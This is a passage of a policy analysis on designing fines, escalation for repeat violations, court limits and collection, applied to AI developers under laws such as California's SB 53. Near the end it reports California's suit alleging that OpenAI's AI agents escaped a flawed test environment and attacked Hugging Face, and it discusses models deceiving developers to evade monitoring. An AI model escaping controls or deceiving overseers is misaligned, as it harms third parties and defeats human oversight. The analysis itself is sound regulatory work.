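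Escalating fines more steeply achieves little. Doubling fines for high-priority violators reduces pollution damage by less than 3%, because most plants already act in response to the existing threat. Fines equal to the extra damage reduce damage by 13%, but they make the average fine more than 180 times as large.

The size of the 164% estimate is much less certain than its direction. In the 2019 draft, the share of high-priority violators under uniform fines could plausibly range from about 7% to 53%. If all plants had the same costs, uniform fines would increase damage by only 21%. The simulation keeps inspection rules the same but removes the stigma of high-priority status along with the higher fines, so fines alone do not account for the whole effect. The data leave out small improvements, such as better maintenance, so escalation could be more effective than estimated.

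### Extra inspections in Gujarat

Repeat offenders also receive more inspections, and an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat suggests that choosing which plants to inspect matters more than the number of visits. For *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state's environmental regulator to double the inspection rate at randomly chosen plants. Officials cited these plants for more than twice as many violations as plants in the control group, but compliance rose only slightly.

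The extra visits rarely reached the worst polluters. When the regulator chose which plants to inspect, it visited half of them less than once a year, but might visit those it expected to be dirtiest ten times. Duflo and colleagues estimate that an inspection the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as a random one. This estimate comes from a model fitted to the experiment's results, not from a direct measurement.

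The finding supports using plants' records to choose which ones to inspect, and inspecting past violators more closely. But the regulator's information about pollution was still poor, and the economists concluded that better monitoring would reduce emissions further. If an authority knows only about the violations it happened to find, its list of past violators will leave out companies that hide theirs well.

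### When a violation should count as a repeat

If the first fine exceeds the gain from a violation divided by the chance of paying, it should deter a second violation too. A repeat violation is a reason to raise the fine because it suggests that the authority underestimated the gain or overestimated the chance of paying. EPA's (2021) penalty policy for vehicles and engines similarly treats a repeat as "usually clear evidence" that the previous response did not deter the violator.

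An AI law has to specify what triggers the higher fine. EPA staff can label a violation high-priority as soon as they have enough information, but the vehicle policy counts an earlier violation only if it led to a settlement, order or judgment. An AI law could use both approaches. The authority would scrutinize a developer more closely as soon as it gave notice of a violation, which would do little harm if the authority was wrong. A later violation would count as a repeat if it began after that notice, but the developer would pay the higher fine only after the authority had proved both violations.

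For prolonged violations, when the higher rate starts should depend on how long a correction takes. If the hypothetical developer needs 20 days to complete its assessment, the higher rate could begin on the 21st day after notice. A time limit alone would miss short, dangerous violations. The Environmental Integrity Project and more than 80 other groups objected to the EPA's seven-day rule because refineries can release large amounts of toxic gas in much less time, although the EPA's policy allows officials to agree on exceptions. Some AI violations should bring the higher rate however briefly they last, because a developer that leaves its model weights unprotected for an hour could lose control of them permanently.

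Companies will also try to stay below any threshold. Heumann (2026) describes how US health officials flagged transplant centres whose patients' survival rates fell below a set level and put them through a review that could close them. Results improved, especially at the weakest centres, but some centres removed high-risk patients from their waiting lists. If three reported incidents a year made an AI developer a high-priority violator, the developer would have a strong reason to classify the third as something else. Missed public deadlines are a safer trigger because a developer can't hide them. Incidents that a developer reports promptly should not count towards the threshold.

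### How much to add, and for how long

The EPA's vehicle policy increases only the part of the penalty that reflects seriousness, by up to 35% for one earlier violation and up to 70% for more than one. If the hypothetical developer's $400 million break-even fine consisted of its $200 million gain and $200 million for seriousness, the total could rise to as much as $470 million for one earlier violation and $540 million for more than one.

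These modest increases make sense when the first fine already recovers the gain, but they are too small to make up for a first fine that is far too low. New York's and Illinois's $3 million maximum for a later violation equals only a day and a half of the developer's gain. Even if the maximum started at $1 million and doubled with each violation, it would not exceed $400 million until the tenth.

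Closer scrutiny can partly substitute for a higher fine. If the authority watched a developer more closely after its first violation, and this raised the chance of it being fined for another from 50% to 80%, the fine needed to deter a repeat would fall from $400 million to $250 million. This is useful where the law caps fines or courts are reluctant to impose very large ones.

A developer also needs a way to return to normal status. The EPA closes an administrative case only when the plant has paid its penalties, finished any agreed projects and shown that it complies. In the Clean Air Act data, about a quarter of high-priority violators that invested in pollution control were still classed as high-priority violators three months later, so the authorities did not accept every attempted correction.

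For AI, counting clean releases would work better than counting clean years, because a developer could earn a clean year by releasing nothing. The law could keep a developer in the stricter group until it had corrected every open violation and released its next three frontier models on time and with complete assessments. A developer that seldom releases models could apply for an audit instead, so that it does not stay in the group for a decade.

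### Whether a new model resets the record

A developer's record of violations should carry over from one model to the next. Otherwise, a developer that skipped the assessment for every model would never pay the higher fine for repeat violations, because each skipped assessment would count as a first violation.

Engine makers must certify new engines before selling them, much as AI developers must assess new models before release. Under the EPA's vehicle policy, selling an uncertified engine counts as a repeat violation if the maker has previously broken any vehicle or engine rule, even if the earlier violation involved a different engine. In other cases, an earlier violation counts as similar if the authority's response should have alerted the company to the problem. By that standard, a developer fined for leaving cyber risks out of one model's assessment would be a repeat violator if it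 left them out of the next, but probably not if it filed a form about its ownership late.

The policy also presumes that companies under common ownership share a record of violations, unless the violator shows that the earlier case would not have alerted it to the problem. An AI law needs the same presumption, or a developer could avoid the higher fines for repeat violations by releasing each model through a new subsidiary.

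A company with many models has more chances to make a mistake, so an AI authority should compare a developer's violations with its number of releases. Two late reports suggest carelessness if the developer has made 40 releases, but suggest that it is ignoring the rule if it has made only two. The authority should also consider, as the EPA's staff do, how many earlier violations there were, how recent and similar they were, and whether the company corrected them.

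### How much of this applies to AI developers

The effect of one company's fine on its competitors probably carries over from pollution law to AI, because there are only a few frontier developers and they would all follow the first case under SB 53 closely. But the effect depends on the maximum fine. Suppose the case convinces a developer that its chance of paying the maximum for a violation is 50% instead of 10%. With a $1 million maximum, its expected penalty rises from $100,000 to $500,000, still far less than a $200 million gain from the violation. With a $600 million maximum, it would rise from $60 million to $300 million, which is more than the gain.

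Shimshack and Ward's finding that the size of a fine matters little does not apply to AI developers. An AI developer can read the maximum fine in the statute and compare it with its expected revenue, whereas a paper mill could not be sure how large its fine would be.

A pollution authority overseeing thousands of plants has to choose which ones to inspect, but an AI regulator could examine every frontier developer every year, as Illinois will require independent auditors to do from 2028. The harder choice is which models and safety claims to check, and the Gujarat experiment suggests that adding routine checks at random would achieve little. Large companies may also respond differently to inspections. *When and why do plants comply?* (2005), a study of 116 pulp and paper mills, found that mills owned by larger firms reacted less to inspections and more to other enforcement actions.

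Escalation itself is harder to transfer to AI, because the Clean Air Act system is slow. At the rate in the data, a high-priority violator takes almost a year and a half on average to make a large investment. The hypothetical developer would gain about $1 billion in that time. Between June and September 2026, OpenAI released the three models in the dispute over missing risk tiers. All three could have come out within the 180 days the EPA allows for formal action on one violation. An AI authority would have to act within weeks for a developer's record to affect its next release.

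There will also be too few AI cases to learn from experience how steeply fines should rise. Blundell and colleagues had more than 2.3 million quarterly observations and still could not estimate the effect of uniform fines precisely. An AI authority would have to calculate the fine from the developer's gain and the probability that it would have to pay, and treat a repeat violation as a sign that the calculation was wrong.

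The most serious difference is in how much harm a first violation can do. Escalation is lenient towards first violations, which is tolerable when a plant leaks a little more than it should and then repairs the leak. Suppose an authority fined the hypothetical developer $100 million for a first violation and set the fine for a repeat high enough to deter it. With a 50% chance of being caught each time, the developer would on average release two models without assessments before it had to stop. It would gain $400 million and pay $100 million. If either model could cause irreversible harm, the heavier fine would come too late to prevent it.

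The first fine for a missing risk assessment on a frontier model should therefore exceed the break-even amount. Lenient first fines suit violations that the developer can fully repair, such as a late filing or an incomplete summary, where a warning and a credible threat of a harsher penalty may be enough.

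## How to tell when a company treats fines as a cost of doing business

A company treats fines as a cost of doing business when it expects a fine, judges the violation worthwhile anyway, and continues. A company that breaks a rule again after paying a fine may have followed this reasoning, or it may have made a mistake, read the law differently or lost control of its staff.

The right remedy for a repeat violation depends on why it happened. A larger fine should stop a company that has weighed the fine against the profit. It will do much less where managers don't know what their staff are doing, and a company that sincerely disputes the law needs a court ruling. In *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Rohit Chopra*, US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) member Chopra (2019) treats repeated lawbreaking as a sign that leaders either approved profitable violations or failed to set up reasonable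 controls.

Wells Fargo's conduct looks more like a failure of control than a decision to treat fines as a cost of doing business. In 2016 US authorities fined the bank $185 million because staff under pressure to meet sales targets had opened accounts without customers' permission. The fine was about 70 times the $2.6 million or so in fees that the bank refunded on those accounts. Inflated sales figures may have helped its share price, but the fees alone could not have made the violation worthwhile. The bank paid much larger sums in 2018 and 2022 for mistreating customers in other ways.

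### DuPont and the chemical C8

DuPont used a chemical called C8, or PFOA, to make Teflon at a plant in West Virginia. Shapira and Zingales (2026), in *Is Pollution Value-Maximizing?*, used thousands of internal documents from lawsuits to reconstruct what the company's executives knew. By 1984 they knew that C8 was toxic and built up in human blood, and DuPont had just found it in local tap water. In May of that year, they met to choose between three options:

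| Option | Cost to DuPont, in 1984 value |
|---|---|
| Stop using C8 | $760 million to $1.5 billion in lost profit |
| Keep using it and burn the waste | $18.8 million |
| Keep using it and release the waste | About $100 million in later payments, if anyone held DuPont to account |

The medical and legal departments wanted to stop. The executives decided to continue without treating the waste, and DuPont more than doubled its production.

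The $18.8 million comes from a memo about the meeting, which put the cost of an incinerator at $1 million to build and $1 million a year to run. The $100 million is the 1984 value of what DuPont eventually paid, about $1.14 billion in settlements, health monitoring and fines, nearly all of it in 2005 and 2017. Shapira and Zingales discounted these payments at 9.8%, the interest rate on short-term government debt in 1984, which made a dollar due in 2017 worth less than five cents when the executives met.

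A company that cared only about profit would have built the incinerator if it saw more than a 19% chance of having to pay (the incinerator's $18.8 million cost divided by the payments' 1984 value of $100 million). The threshold was that high largely because the payments came so late. If the whole $1.14 billion had been due after ten years, it would have been worth about $450 million in 1984, and a 4% chance of paying would have justified the incinerator.

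Shapira and Zingales think the executives must have put the chance of DuPont being held to account below 19%, because it depended on several lucky events. The farmers who first sued found, through a family connection, a lawyer who normally defended chemical companies. DuPont's staff had written candid emails without realising that the other side could obtain them. West Virginia's highest court had just let people exposed to a toxic substance claim the cost of medical checks before they fell ill. The lawyers then spent settlement money on a health study of about 65,000 people, which linked C8 to six diseases. If each of these events had an independent 50% chance, all four would happen about 6% of the time.

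That calculation probably understates the risk, since a different lawsuit could have succeeded. Better evidence comes from 1991, when the EPA offered chemical companies reduced penalties for reporting risks they had kept to themselves. The companies sent in 11,000 reports, four times as many as in the previous 15 years. An executive in 1984 had good reason to think companies could keep such information secret.

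DuPont clearly expected trouble, because insiders called C8 the company's "number one legal issue", and it continued anyway. But the evidence doesn't show that its executives judged polluting to be worth the liability. Shapira and Zingales made that comparison themselves and could not establish what odds the executives had in mind. The memo also recorded a consensus that low-level exposure was not a health hazard, although it left out important findings. The study therefore shows that polluting could have been profitable even for executives who foresaw the full cost, but does not prove that DuPont's executives reasoned this way.

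Most of the company's costs came from private lawsuits. Regulators' fines totalled $16.7 million, less than the cost of the incinerator even without discounting them for the delay. Few of the people responsible had much to lose personally either. By 2003, when the press began to cover the case seriously, 19 of the 29 directors from 1984 had died or retired.

Secrecy made the long delay possible. In 1991 DuPont's executives refused to pay for more research on C8 and decided to "do the study after we are sued". Shapira and Zingales warn that heavier sanctions alone may give companies more reason to suppress information. For AI developers, the closest parallel is concealing an incident or an unwelcome test result.

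### When a fine makes a violation seem acceptable

DuPont's executives may have weighed a liability that already existed. A new fine can also change how people think about the rule. Gneezy and Rustichini (2000), in *A Fine is a Price*, studied ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, where some parents collected their children after the 4 p.m. closing time. After counting late pick-ups for four weeks, they introduced a fine at six randomly chosen centres of 10 shekels (about $2.70) per child for parents who arrived more than ten minutes late. They removed the fine at the start of week 17.

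| Average late pick-ups per centre per week | Weeks 1–4, no fine | Weeks 5–16, fine at six centres | Weeks 17–20, fine removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six centres with the fine | 8.0 | 16.4 | 18.7 |
| Four centres without it | 10.0 | 9.2 | 8.3 |

Late pickups by parents doubled under the fine and stayed high after it ended. Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations. Parents may have felt guilty about imposing on the teachers until the fine made lateness seem like a service they could buy. Or they may have feared an unknown punishment, such as losing their child's place, and concluded from the fine that nothing worse would happen. The experiment cannot show which explanation is right.

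Other evidence suggests that the result depends on the design of the fine. *La construction d'une sanction* (Deschamps and Pénin, 2014) describes a French town where late pick-ups fell from about 159 a month to 96 in the year after a fine began. The fine rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income, and the town could exclude a child as a last resort. The town had also consulted parents and explained how lateness affected staff. The study compares one year with the next and has no control group, so other changes may have contributed. People asked in online surveys to imagine the day-care situation also say that a fine would make them late less often, and that they would return to their old habits once it ended.

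Kornhauser, Lu and Tontrup (2019), in *Testing a Fine is a Price in the Lab*, paid people in advance to do a task. Anyone who broke the agreement left a partner with extra work. Fines payable to the partner made no difference on average, because they reduced compliance among people who cared about others and increased it among the more selfish. When the same kind of payment went to the experimenter, the people who cared about others complied more. People apparently saw paying the victim as a fair exchange and paying a third party as a punishment.

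Companies resemble these parents only in part. A company doesn't feel guilt, though its employees may, and a safety team that argues "this is illegal" could lose influence once a colleague can reply that the fine is $1 million. The idea that a fine shows people the worst that can happen applies more directly to companies. AI developers don't yet know how harshly California will enforce SB 53. If the first case ends in a small fine and nothing else, they may fear the law less. The fine in Gneezy and Rustichini's study was less than the price of an hour of babysitting, and they accept that a large enough fine would reduce lateness.

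### Meta's $5 billion privacy fine

Facebook, now called Meta, agreed in 2012 to an FTC order that barred it from misleading users about who could see their data. In July 2019 the FTC (2019) announced that the company would pay $5 billion for violating the order. The FTC said Facebook had let outside apps collect data that users thought they had restricted to friends, much the same conduct that had led to the order.

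Money clearly influenced the violations. According to internal documents Chopra describes, Facebook let apps collect excessive data if they spent enough on advertising, and cut off apps that spent less. This does not show that Facebook expected a fine and accepted it. The commissioners who approved the settlement cited no sworn testimony from Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, so the public record contains little evidence of what the company's leaders expected.

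Simons, Phillips and Wilson (2019), in *Statement of Chairman Joe Simons and Commissioners Noah Joshua Phillips*, argued that Facebook's fine would deter the company and others because it equalled about 9% of Facebook's 2018 revenue and 23% of its profit. They thought a court would have imposed a much smaller fine. In an earlier case over illegal telemarketing, a judge had fined Dish Network $168 million when the theoretical maximum was more than $727 billion.

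Chopra objected that the majority had not estimated Facebook's gain, whereas the FTC's 2012 penalty against Google was more than five times Google's gain. Facebook's revenue from 2012 to 2018 was about $167 billion, so the $5 billion fine exceeded its gain only if the violations added less than 3% of that amount to its profit. Nobody has published the figures needed to check. Rebecca Kelly Slaughter, the other dissenting commissioner, also doubted that the penalty would deter Facebook, according to the Washington Examiner's *FTC slaps Facebook with $5B fine over privacy missteps*.

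In May 2023 the FTC alleged that Meta had not fully complied with the order from its $5 billion settlement and had misled parents about an app for children. Meta denied this and challenged the agency in court. An allegation is weak evidence that the penalty failed to deter Meta, and the settlement's new reporting duties also made later breaches easier to find.

### Meta's estimates of fines for scam advertising

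Internal documents about a different problem, scam advertisements, provide much stronger evidence of Meta's reasoning. Reuters obtained the documents and published its findings in late 2025, in articles collected in The Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters*. In one document, Meta anticipated fines of up to $1 billion. In another, from November 2024, it put revenue from the scam ads with the highest legal risk at $3.5 billion every six months, and said this almost certainly exceeded the cost of any settlement with regulators. According to the same document, Meta's leaders decided to act only in response to impending regulation.

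Revenue overstates the gain because running ads costs money. At Meta's 2024 operating margin of 42%, $7 billion in annual revenue would produce about $2.9 billion in profit, still almost three times the largest fine the company anticipated.

According to the documents, a special Meta team cut scams and other banned ads from 19% to 9% of the company's Chinese advertising revenue in the second half of 2024. Meta then disbanded the team, and the share rose to about 16% by mid-2025. When staff asked whether Meta would penalise high-spending Chinese partners involved in scams, the answer was reportedly "No", because of the effect on revenue (Fortune, 2025).

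Meta says the documents give a selective and distorted picture. It denies having a policy of acting only when forced, says the China team was always temporary, and reports that user complaints about scam ads fell by 58% in 18 months. The documents also include targets for reducing the share of revenue from banned ads. Advertisers create the scams, and Meta's legal liability for them differs between countries. Even so, the documents contain a comparison missing from the DuPont case, between an expected fine and a larger gain, followed by a decision to move slowly.

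### Repeat offenders and European privacy fines

Such documents rarely become public, so researchers and officials often have to rely on counts of repeat offences. In 2022 Lisa Monaco, then the US Deputy Attorney General, said that between 10% and 20% of large corporate criminal settlements involved companies that had settled before. This figure is a share of settlements, so it does not measure how many punished companies offend again. It is also not adjusted for company size.

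A company can respond to a fine by changing its legal justification while keeping the disputed practice. In January 2023, Ireland's regulator fined Meta €390 million under European privacy law for personalising ads without a valid legal basis. Meta had relied on its contract with users. It switched to claiming "legitimate interests" and continued to show the ads. In November 2023, it began asking European users to consent or pay for an ad-free service. By then, the EU's top court had ruled on the issue, Norway had been fining Meta about $100,000 a day since August, and European regulators had agreed on a wider ban.

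This sequence fits either a company that found the fine affordable or one that believed its second legal argument would succeed. It suggests that the €390 million fine was not enough by itself. The Norwegian daily fine was tiny compared with Meta's revenue, so the prospect of a ban probably mattered more.

### How much a damaged reputation adds

A company that breaks the law may also lose customers and investors, which would make a small fine more effective than it looks. Jonathan Karpoff, John Lott and Eric Wehrly tested this in *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (2005) by measuring how share prices responded to news of environmental violations. The companies' losses in market value were about as large as their legal penalties, so investors were apparently reacting to the expected fines and cleanup costs and expected little further loss from damage to reputation.

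In a 2008 study of companies caught falsifying their accounts, Karpoff, Lee and Martin estimated that the loss from damaged reputation was more than 7.5 times the legal penalties. In a 2017 study of British financial firms, Armour, Mayer and Polo found that market value fell by almost nine times the fine when a firm had wronged its own customers or investors. They found no reputational loss when the victims were outsiders.

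The likely reason is that customers and investors who feel cheated can take their money elsewhere, while people living near a polluting factory usually don't buy from it or invest in it. An AI developer that omits an assessment of catastrophic risk mostly endangers outsiders, so it should expect to lose little business or investment. It would probably lose much more by lying to business customers about a model's security.

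When an authority calculates a fine, it can subtract the business a developer would lose if the violation became public. If the hypothetical developer would lose $150 million this way, the fine needed to deter its 100-day violation falls from $400 million to $250 million. The authority should have evidence for its estimate of the loss, because a developer facing a fine has an incentive to exaggerate the harm to its reputation.

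### Signs that a regulator can check

The most direct evidence that a company treats fines as a cost of doing business is a document, written before or during the violation, that compares the likely fine with the profit. For the hypothetical developer, it might be a launch plan that lists a $1 million fine next to $200 million in expected gains. An accounting entry, such as the $3 billion Facebook set aside for the FTC fine in early 2019, is much weaker evidence because accounting rules require a company to record a loss once it is probable. The absence of a document also proves little, because companies may avoid creating one. For example, a DuPont lawyer held workshops on how to avoid leaving a paper trail about C8.

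A company that pays a fine but continues the violation has shown that the fine was not enough to make it stop. This is strong evidence that the company chose to pay rather than comply when the correction is clear, cheap and within its control, such as publishing a finished report. The evidence is weaker when the parties disagree about what the law requires, as Apple and the Dutch competition authority did. A regulator should also look for effective corrections that the company later withdrew, as Meta did with its China team. A company that reverses an effective fix because of lost revenue can hardly blame poor controls for the violations that follow.

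A developer that pays a fine and repeats the breach with its next model may be treating fines as a cost of doing business, since it can no longer say that it didn't know the rule. The repeat may still come from a careless team, so the regulator should ask who approved the second release and whether anyone warned them. Repeats before any notice or fine, such as OpenAI's three releases without risk tiers, are much weaker evidence.

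If a fine is smaller than the estimated gain from a violation, the company could profit from the violation, but that doesn't show that profit was its motive. Pollution data show that many companies obey rules even when breaking them would be profitable. Under California's $1 million maximum, almost any violation that delays a safety cost or speeds up a major release would meet this test, so the test cannot distinguish cynical developers from careless ones. But the authority does not need to prove a motive before asking for a higher fine, because the next developer may weigh the fine against the gain even if this one did not.

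## Court limits, collection and orders to stop

An authority that seeks a higher fine still needs a court to approve it and then has to collect it. The court may reduce the fine, and the authority may collect only part of it. Some violations also need a remedy other than money.

### How large a fine the US Constitution allows

The Eighth Amendment forbids "excessive fines". The Supreme Court first struck down a payment under this clause in *United States v. Bajakajian* (1998). Hosep Bajakajian had tried to leave the country with $357,144 in cash without declaring it, and the government wanted to keep it all. The money was lawful, and the maximum fine under the sentencing guidelines was $5,000. By five votes to four, the Court held that taking the whole sum would be "grossly disproportional" to the offence.

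This precedent is useful to AI developers because Bajakajian's offence was also a failure to report. The Court reasoned that he had deprived the government only of information, and a developer could say the same about a missing risk assessment. The authority could answer that this information concerns catastrophic risk and that the developer made $200 million by withholding it. The Court also told judges to respect legislators' views about punishment, so a large fine is more likely to survive a challenge if the statute clearly allows it.

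The Excessive Fines Clause has bound the states since *Timbs v. Indiana* (2019). California's courts consider how blameworthy the defendant was, how the penalty compares with the harm and with penalties under similar laws, and whether the defendant can pay. A $400 million fine for one missing document would be hard to justify by comparison with similar laws, since all three state frontier laws set a $1 million penalty for a first violation. It would be much easier to justify on the developer's ability to pay. When Johnson & Johnson challenged its $302 million fine for misleading marketing, the appeal court noted that the company could easily afford it.

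When a company challenges a daily fine as excessive, the court has to decide whether to judge each day's amount or the total. The Colorado Supreme Court considered this question in 2019, after a motel company let its workers' compensation insurance lapse for years and was fined a total of $841,200 in daily fines. It held that the Excessive Fines Clause protects companies and that each day's fine should be judged separately. The US Supreme Court has not settled either point.

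Under Colorado's approach, a constant fine of $4 million a day could continue without a cap, provided $4 million is proportionate to one day of violation. A fine that doubles is much easier to challenge. Twitter faced one that started at $50,000 and doubled daily. On that schedule, the 20th day alone would cost about $26 billion, although a missing assessment is hardly more serious on day 20 than on day 1.

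Steep fines are safer when they enforce a court order. In *International Union, United Mine Workers v. Bagwell* (1994), a Virginia judge had fined a union more than $64 million for repeatedly breaking an order about its conduct during a strike. The Supreme Court held that the $52 million still in dispute was criminal punishment and required a jury. It said a judge alone can impose a daily fine for failing to do something a court has ordered, if the fine stops when the defendant obeys. A daily fine for disobeying an order to publish an assessment fits this rule, so an authority that wants a rising fine should get the order first.

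### Juries and fair notice

The Seventh Amendment guarantees a jury in many federal civil cases. In *Tull v. United States* (1987), the government sought nearly $23 million from a property developer who had filled in wetlands. The Supreme Court held that a jury had to decide whether he broke the law but that a judge could set the penalty.

*SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024) applied the right to a jury trial to agencies that impose fines themselves. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had used an in-house judge to fine a hedge fund manager $300,000 for fraud, and the Supreme Court held that he was entitled to a jury. A federal agency that wanted to fine a developer for false safety claims would probably have to sue in court. It is less certain that the agency would have to sue over a missing assessment, because a 1977 decision, *Atlas Roofing*, let an agency impose fines for breaches of new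 workplace safety duties, and *Jarkesy* did not overrule it.

Jury rights delay a fine more than they limit its size. If a trial takes 18 months to arrange, the hypothetical developer earns about $1.1 billion in the meantime, so the daily fine should keep accruing until the verdict. In criminal cases, the jury must also find how many days the violation lasted. A gas company convicted of storing mercury without a permit faced up to $50,000 a day, and the trial judge calculated a maximum of $38.1 million from 762 days. The Supreme Court rejected that method in *Southern Union v. United States* (2012) because the jury had not decided the number of days.

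The Seventh Amendment does not bind state courts. California's Supreme Court ruled in 2020 that defendants have no right to a jury when the state seeks civil penalties under its Unfair Competition Law. No court has decided whether the same is true of SB 53.

A company must also have fair notice of what the law requires. In 1995 a federal appeals court accepted the EPA's interpretation of a rule on toxic waste but cancelled General Electric's $25,000 fine, because the company could not have worked out that interpretation from the rule. OpenAI could make a similar argument about GPT-5.3-Codex, since it called the relevant part of its framework "ambiguous", but a court might have little sympathy because OpenAI wrote the framework. Once an authority has told a developer in writing what is wrong, the developer largely loses this defence for the days that follow. The steepest part of a penalty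 schedule should therefore start after that written notice.

### Proportionality and double punishment in the EU

The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights requires penalties to be proportionate to the offence. A developer can challenge an AI Act fine in the EU's courts, which may cancel, reduce or increase it. Increases are rare, but the possibility of one makes a weak appeal slightly riskier.

The Charter also restricts double punishment. Italy's competition authority fined Volkswagen €5 million in 2016 over diesel cars rigged to cheat on emissions tests. German prosecutors fined the company €1 billion in 2018, and their decision became final before the Italian one. In 2023 the EU's top court held that the Italian fine could stand only if the two authorities had properly coordinated their cases, and it saw no sign that they had.

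In a 2022 case about the Belgian postal company bpost, the same court allowed two authorities to fine a company for the same conduct if their laws pursue different aims, the company can foresee both cases, and the authorities coordinate and keep the total proportionate. Failing to assess an AI model could breach privacy law as well as the AI Act if the model handles personal data. If a privacy authority imposed a small fine without consulting the Commission, the developer could use that fine to contest a much larger one under the AI Act. The rule against punishing the same conduct twice should not protect a developer that continues the violation after its first fine, because the later days are new conduct.

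American law has no comparable rule for civil fines from different states. Boone reported that OpenAI was already facing lawsuits from at least eight states over ChatGPT's effects on users when California sued it in November. Several states could likewise fine a developer for the same missing assessment, unless Congress overrides their laws.

### From the fine announced to the money paid

Ireland's Data Protection Commission, the main European privacy regulator for many large American technology companies, imposed just over €4 billion in fines between 2020 and 2025. It had collected about €20 million, or 0.5%. Much of the rest may still be collected, because companies had appealed against most of the large fines and Ireland cannot collect a fine until a court confirms it.

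The European Commission handles appeals better because it makes companies pay the fine provisionally or provide a bank guarantee while they appeal, so they gain less by delaying. A court can still cancel the fine. In 2022, an EU court cancelled most of the Commission's 2009 decision against Intel, including the €1.06 billion fine.

Authorities also reduce fines before anyone appeals. In 2019 Britain's privacy regulator announced that it intended to fine British Airways £183 million for a data breach, but in 2020 it fined the airline £20 million. Under published rules, the European Commission takes 10% off fines for cartel members that settle, and Britain's Financial Conduct Authority takes off up to 30%. A settlement saves the authority a trial it might lose, but developers will factor in a predictable discount.

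Tax deductions can reduce the cost further. Under US law, companies cannot deduct fines, but they can deduct restitution, repairs and the cost of coming into compliance if the settlement labels the payments that way. BP agreed in 2015 to pay $20.8 billion over the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, and the settlement ruled out a deduction for only $5.5 billion of that. An authority that announces one large total should therefore state how much of it the company can deduct.

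Suppose an authority announces a $400 million fine against the invented developer, which pays tax at 25% and has a 10% cost of capital:

| Step | What the penalty costs the developer |
|---|---|
| Fine announced | $400 million |
| 20% settlement discount | $320 million |
| A quarter of the settlement is deductible | $300 million |
| Payment four years later, without interest | $205 million |

If the developer has a 50% chance of being caught, its expected cost is about $102 million, half of its gain from the violation. The authority would have to announce a fine of about $780 million for it to be worth $400 million. Charging interest at the developer's cost of capital would remove the largest reduction in the fine's value.

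Insurance can shift the cost of a fine from the developer to its insurer. California bars insurers from covering fines in suits that the Attorney General brings under the Unfair Competition Law, but that ban does not mention SB 53. Another California rule excludes wilful acts from cover, but a developer that broke SB 53 through carelessness might be able to claim on a policy. Legislators could close this gap by adding a sentence that bars insurers from covering SB 53 fines.

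American courts generally refuse to collect fines for foreign governments, so a European authority may be unable to collect from an American developer with no assets in Europe, as with Clearview. American authorities would have the same problem with a Chinese laboratory that publishes its model weights and has no US business. An authority could require a foreign developer to deposit money before releasing a model, but this works only if the authority can keep the model off the market until the developer pays.

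A domestic group can also put a risky business in a subsidiary with few assets. In *The Limits of Limited Liability* (2021), Pat Akey and Ian Appel studied a 1998 Supreme Court decision that made it harder to hold parent companies responsible for their subsidiaries' pollution. Toxic emissions from the affected subsidiaries rose by 5% to 9%. An AI law that made the parent liable for unpaid fines would remove the incentive to use such a subsidiary to avoid paying them.

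### California's suit against OpenAI

California's November suit asks for several remedies besides fines. Its first claim is that OpenAI created a public nuisance, meaning that its conduct unreasonably endangered the public. The California Attorney General argues that the July attack on Hugging Face was foreseeable. The state alleges that OpenAI had removed safeguards from models it knew to be dangerous and tested them in a flawed environment, while missing signs that agents had already escaped. The second claim, under the Unfair Competition Law, is that OpenAI misled users and the public by promising strict control of these tests.

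California wants an injunction, an order to stop the harm, civil penalties and the surrender of profits, according to *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026). The penalties come under the Unfair Competition claim. Nuisance law doesn't provide for them, but it gives a judge broad power to order changes.

OpenAI objects that the suit singles it out for an industry-wide problem. Its spokesperson told Boone that the company had strengthened its safeguards since the attack, published technical and independent reports, and created a framework for identifying agents that depart from its instructions. A judge could accept all of this and still order changes if the state shows that the danger continues.

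Neither the caption nor the introduction of the complaint mentions SB 53. That law defines four types of "critical safety incident" that developers must report. According to a California State Assembly analysis, one covers the theft of model weights and another covers loss of control, but only if someone dies or is injured. A third covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. The attack on Hugging Face caused none of these harms.

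The fourth type requires no injury, but the model must have deceived its developer to get around controls or monitoring. The deception must have happened outside a test designed to produce it, and in a way that shows materially higher catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, concluded that the attack might meet some of these conditions but that its meeting all of them was far less clear. The agents may simply have used every available route to solve their task. The condition about testing is arguably met, because the test measured hacking ability and was not designed to provoke a real attack. The increase in catastrophic risk is the hardest condition to prove.

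The state's emergency office judged that the attack fell below the threshold and told Mission Local that the law is not meant to make AI companies report every security incident. OpenAI has since asked for a wider definition covering conduct that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

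SB 53 also prohibits some misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with a penalty of up to $1 million for each. The state could perhaps have applied that clause to OpenAI's promises about testing, but it would have had to connect each statement to a catastrophe on the scale the law defines. The Unfair Competition Law covers misleading statements much more generally. Because it is a general law, it is also more likely than SB 53 to survive if Congress displaces state AI safety rules.

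Nuisance claims can produce large orders, but they can take many years. Santa Clara County sued makers of lead paint in 2000, and other California governments joined. A judge ordered the companies to pay $1.15 billion to make homes safe. An appeals court narrowed the order to older houses, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019. But in 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million nuisance judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioids. OpenAI could argue that nuisance law was never meant to regulate how a company tests software.

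### Orders to correct or suspend

A correction order requires the developer to do something specific, such as publish an assessment by a certain date. A suspension order takes the model off the market, or stops a test, until the developer complies. A company that disobeys either order faces contempt of court. A suspension also ends the developer's daily gain from the violation, so there is no need to calculate it.

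SB 53's penalty clause provides only for fines. But the Unfair Competition Law covers business practices that break other laws, so the Attorney General could probably use it to seek an order enforcing SB 53.

Italy provides the best AI example of an order to stop. On 30 March 2023 its privacy authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in the country the next day. The service returned on 28 April with clearer privacy information, an age check and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training. The authority fined OpenAI €15 million 20 months later. OpenAI had no financial reason to delay the changes while the service was suspended. But these changes were fairly easy, and a proper test for dangerous capabilities might take much longer.

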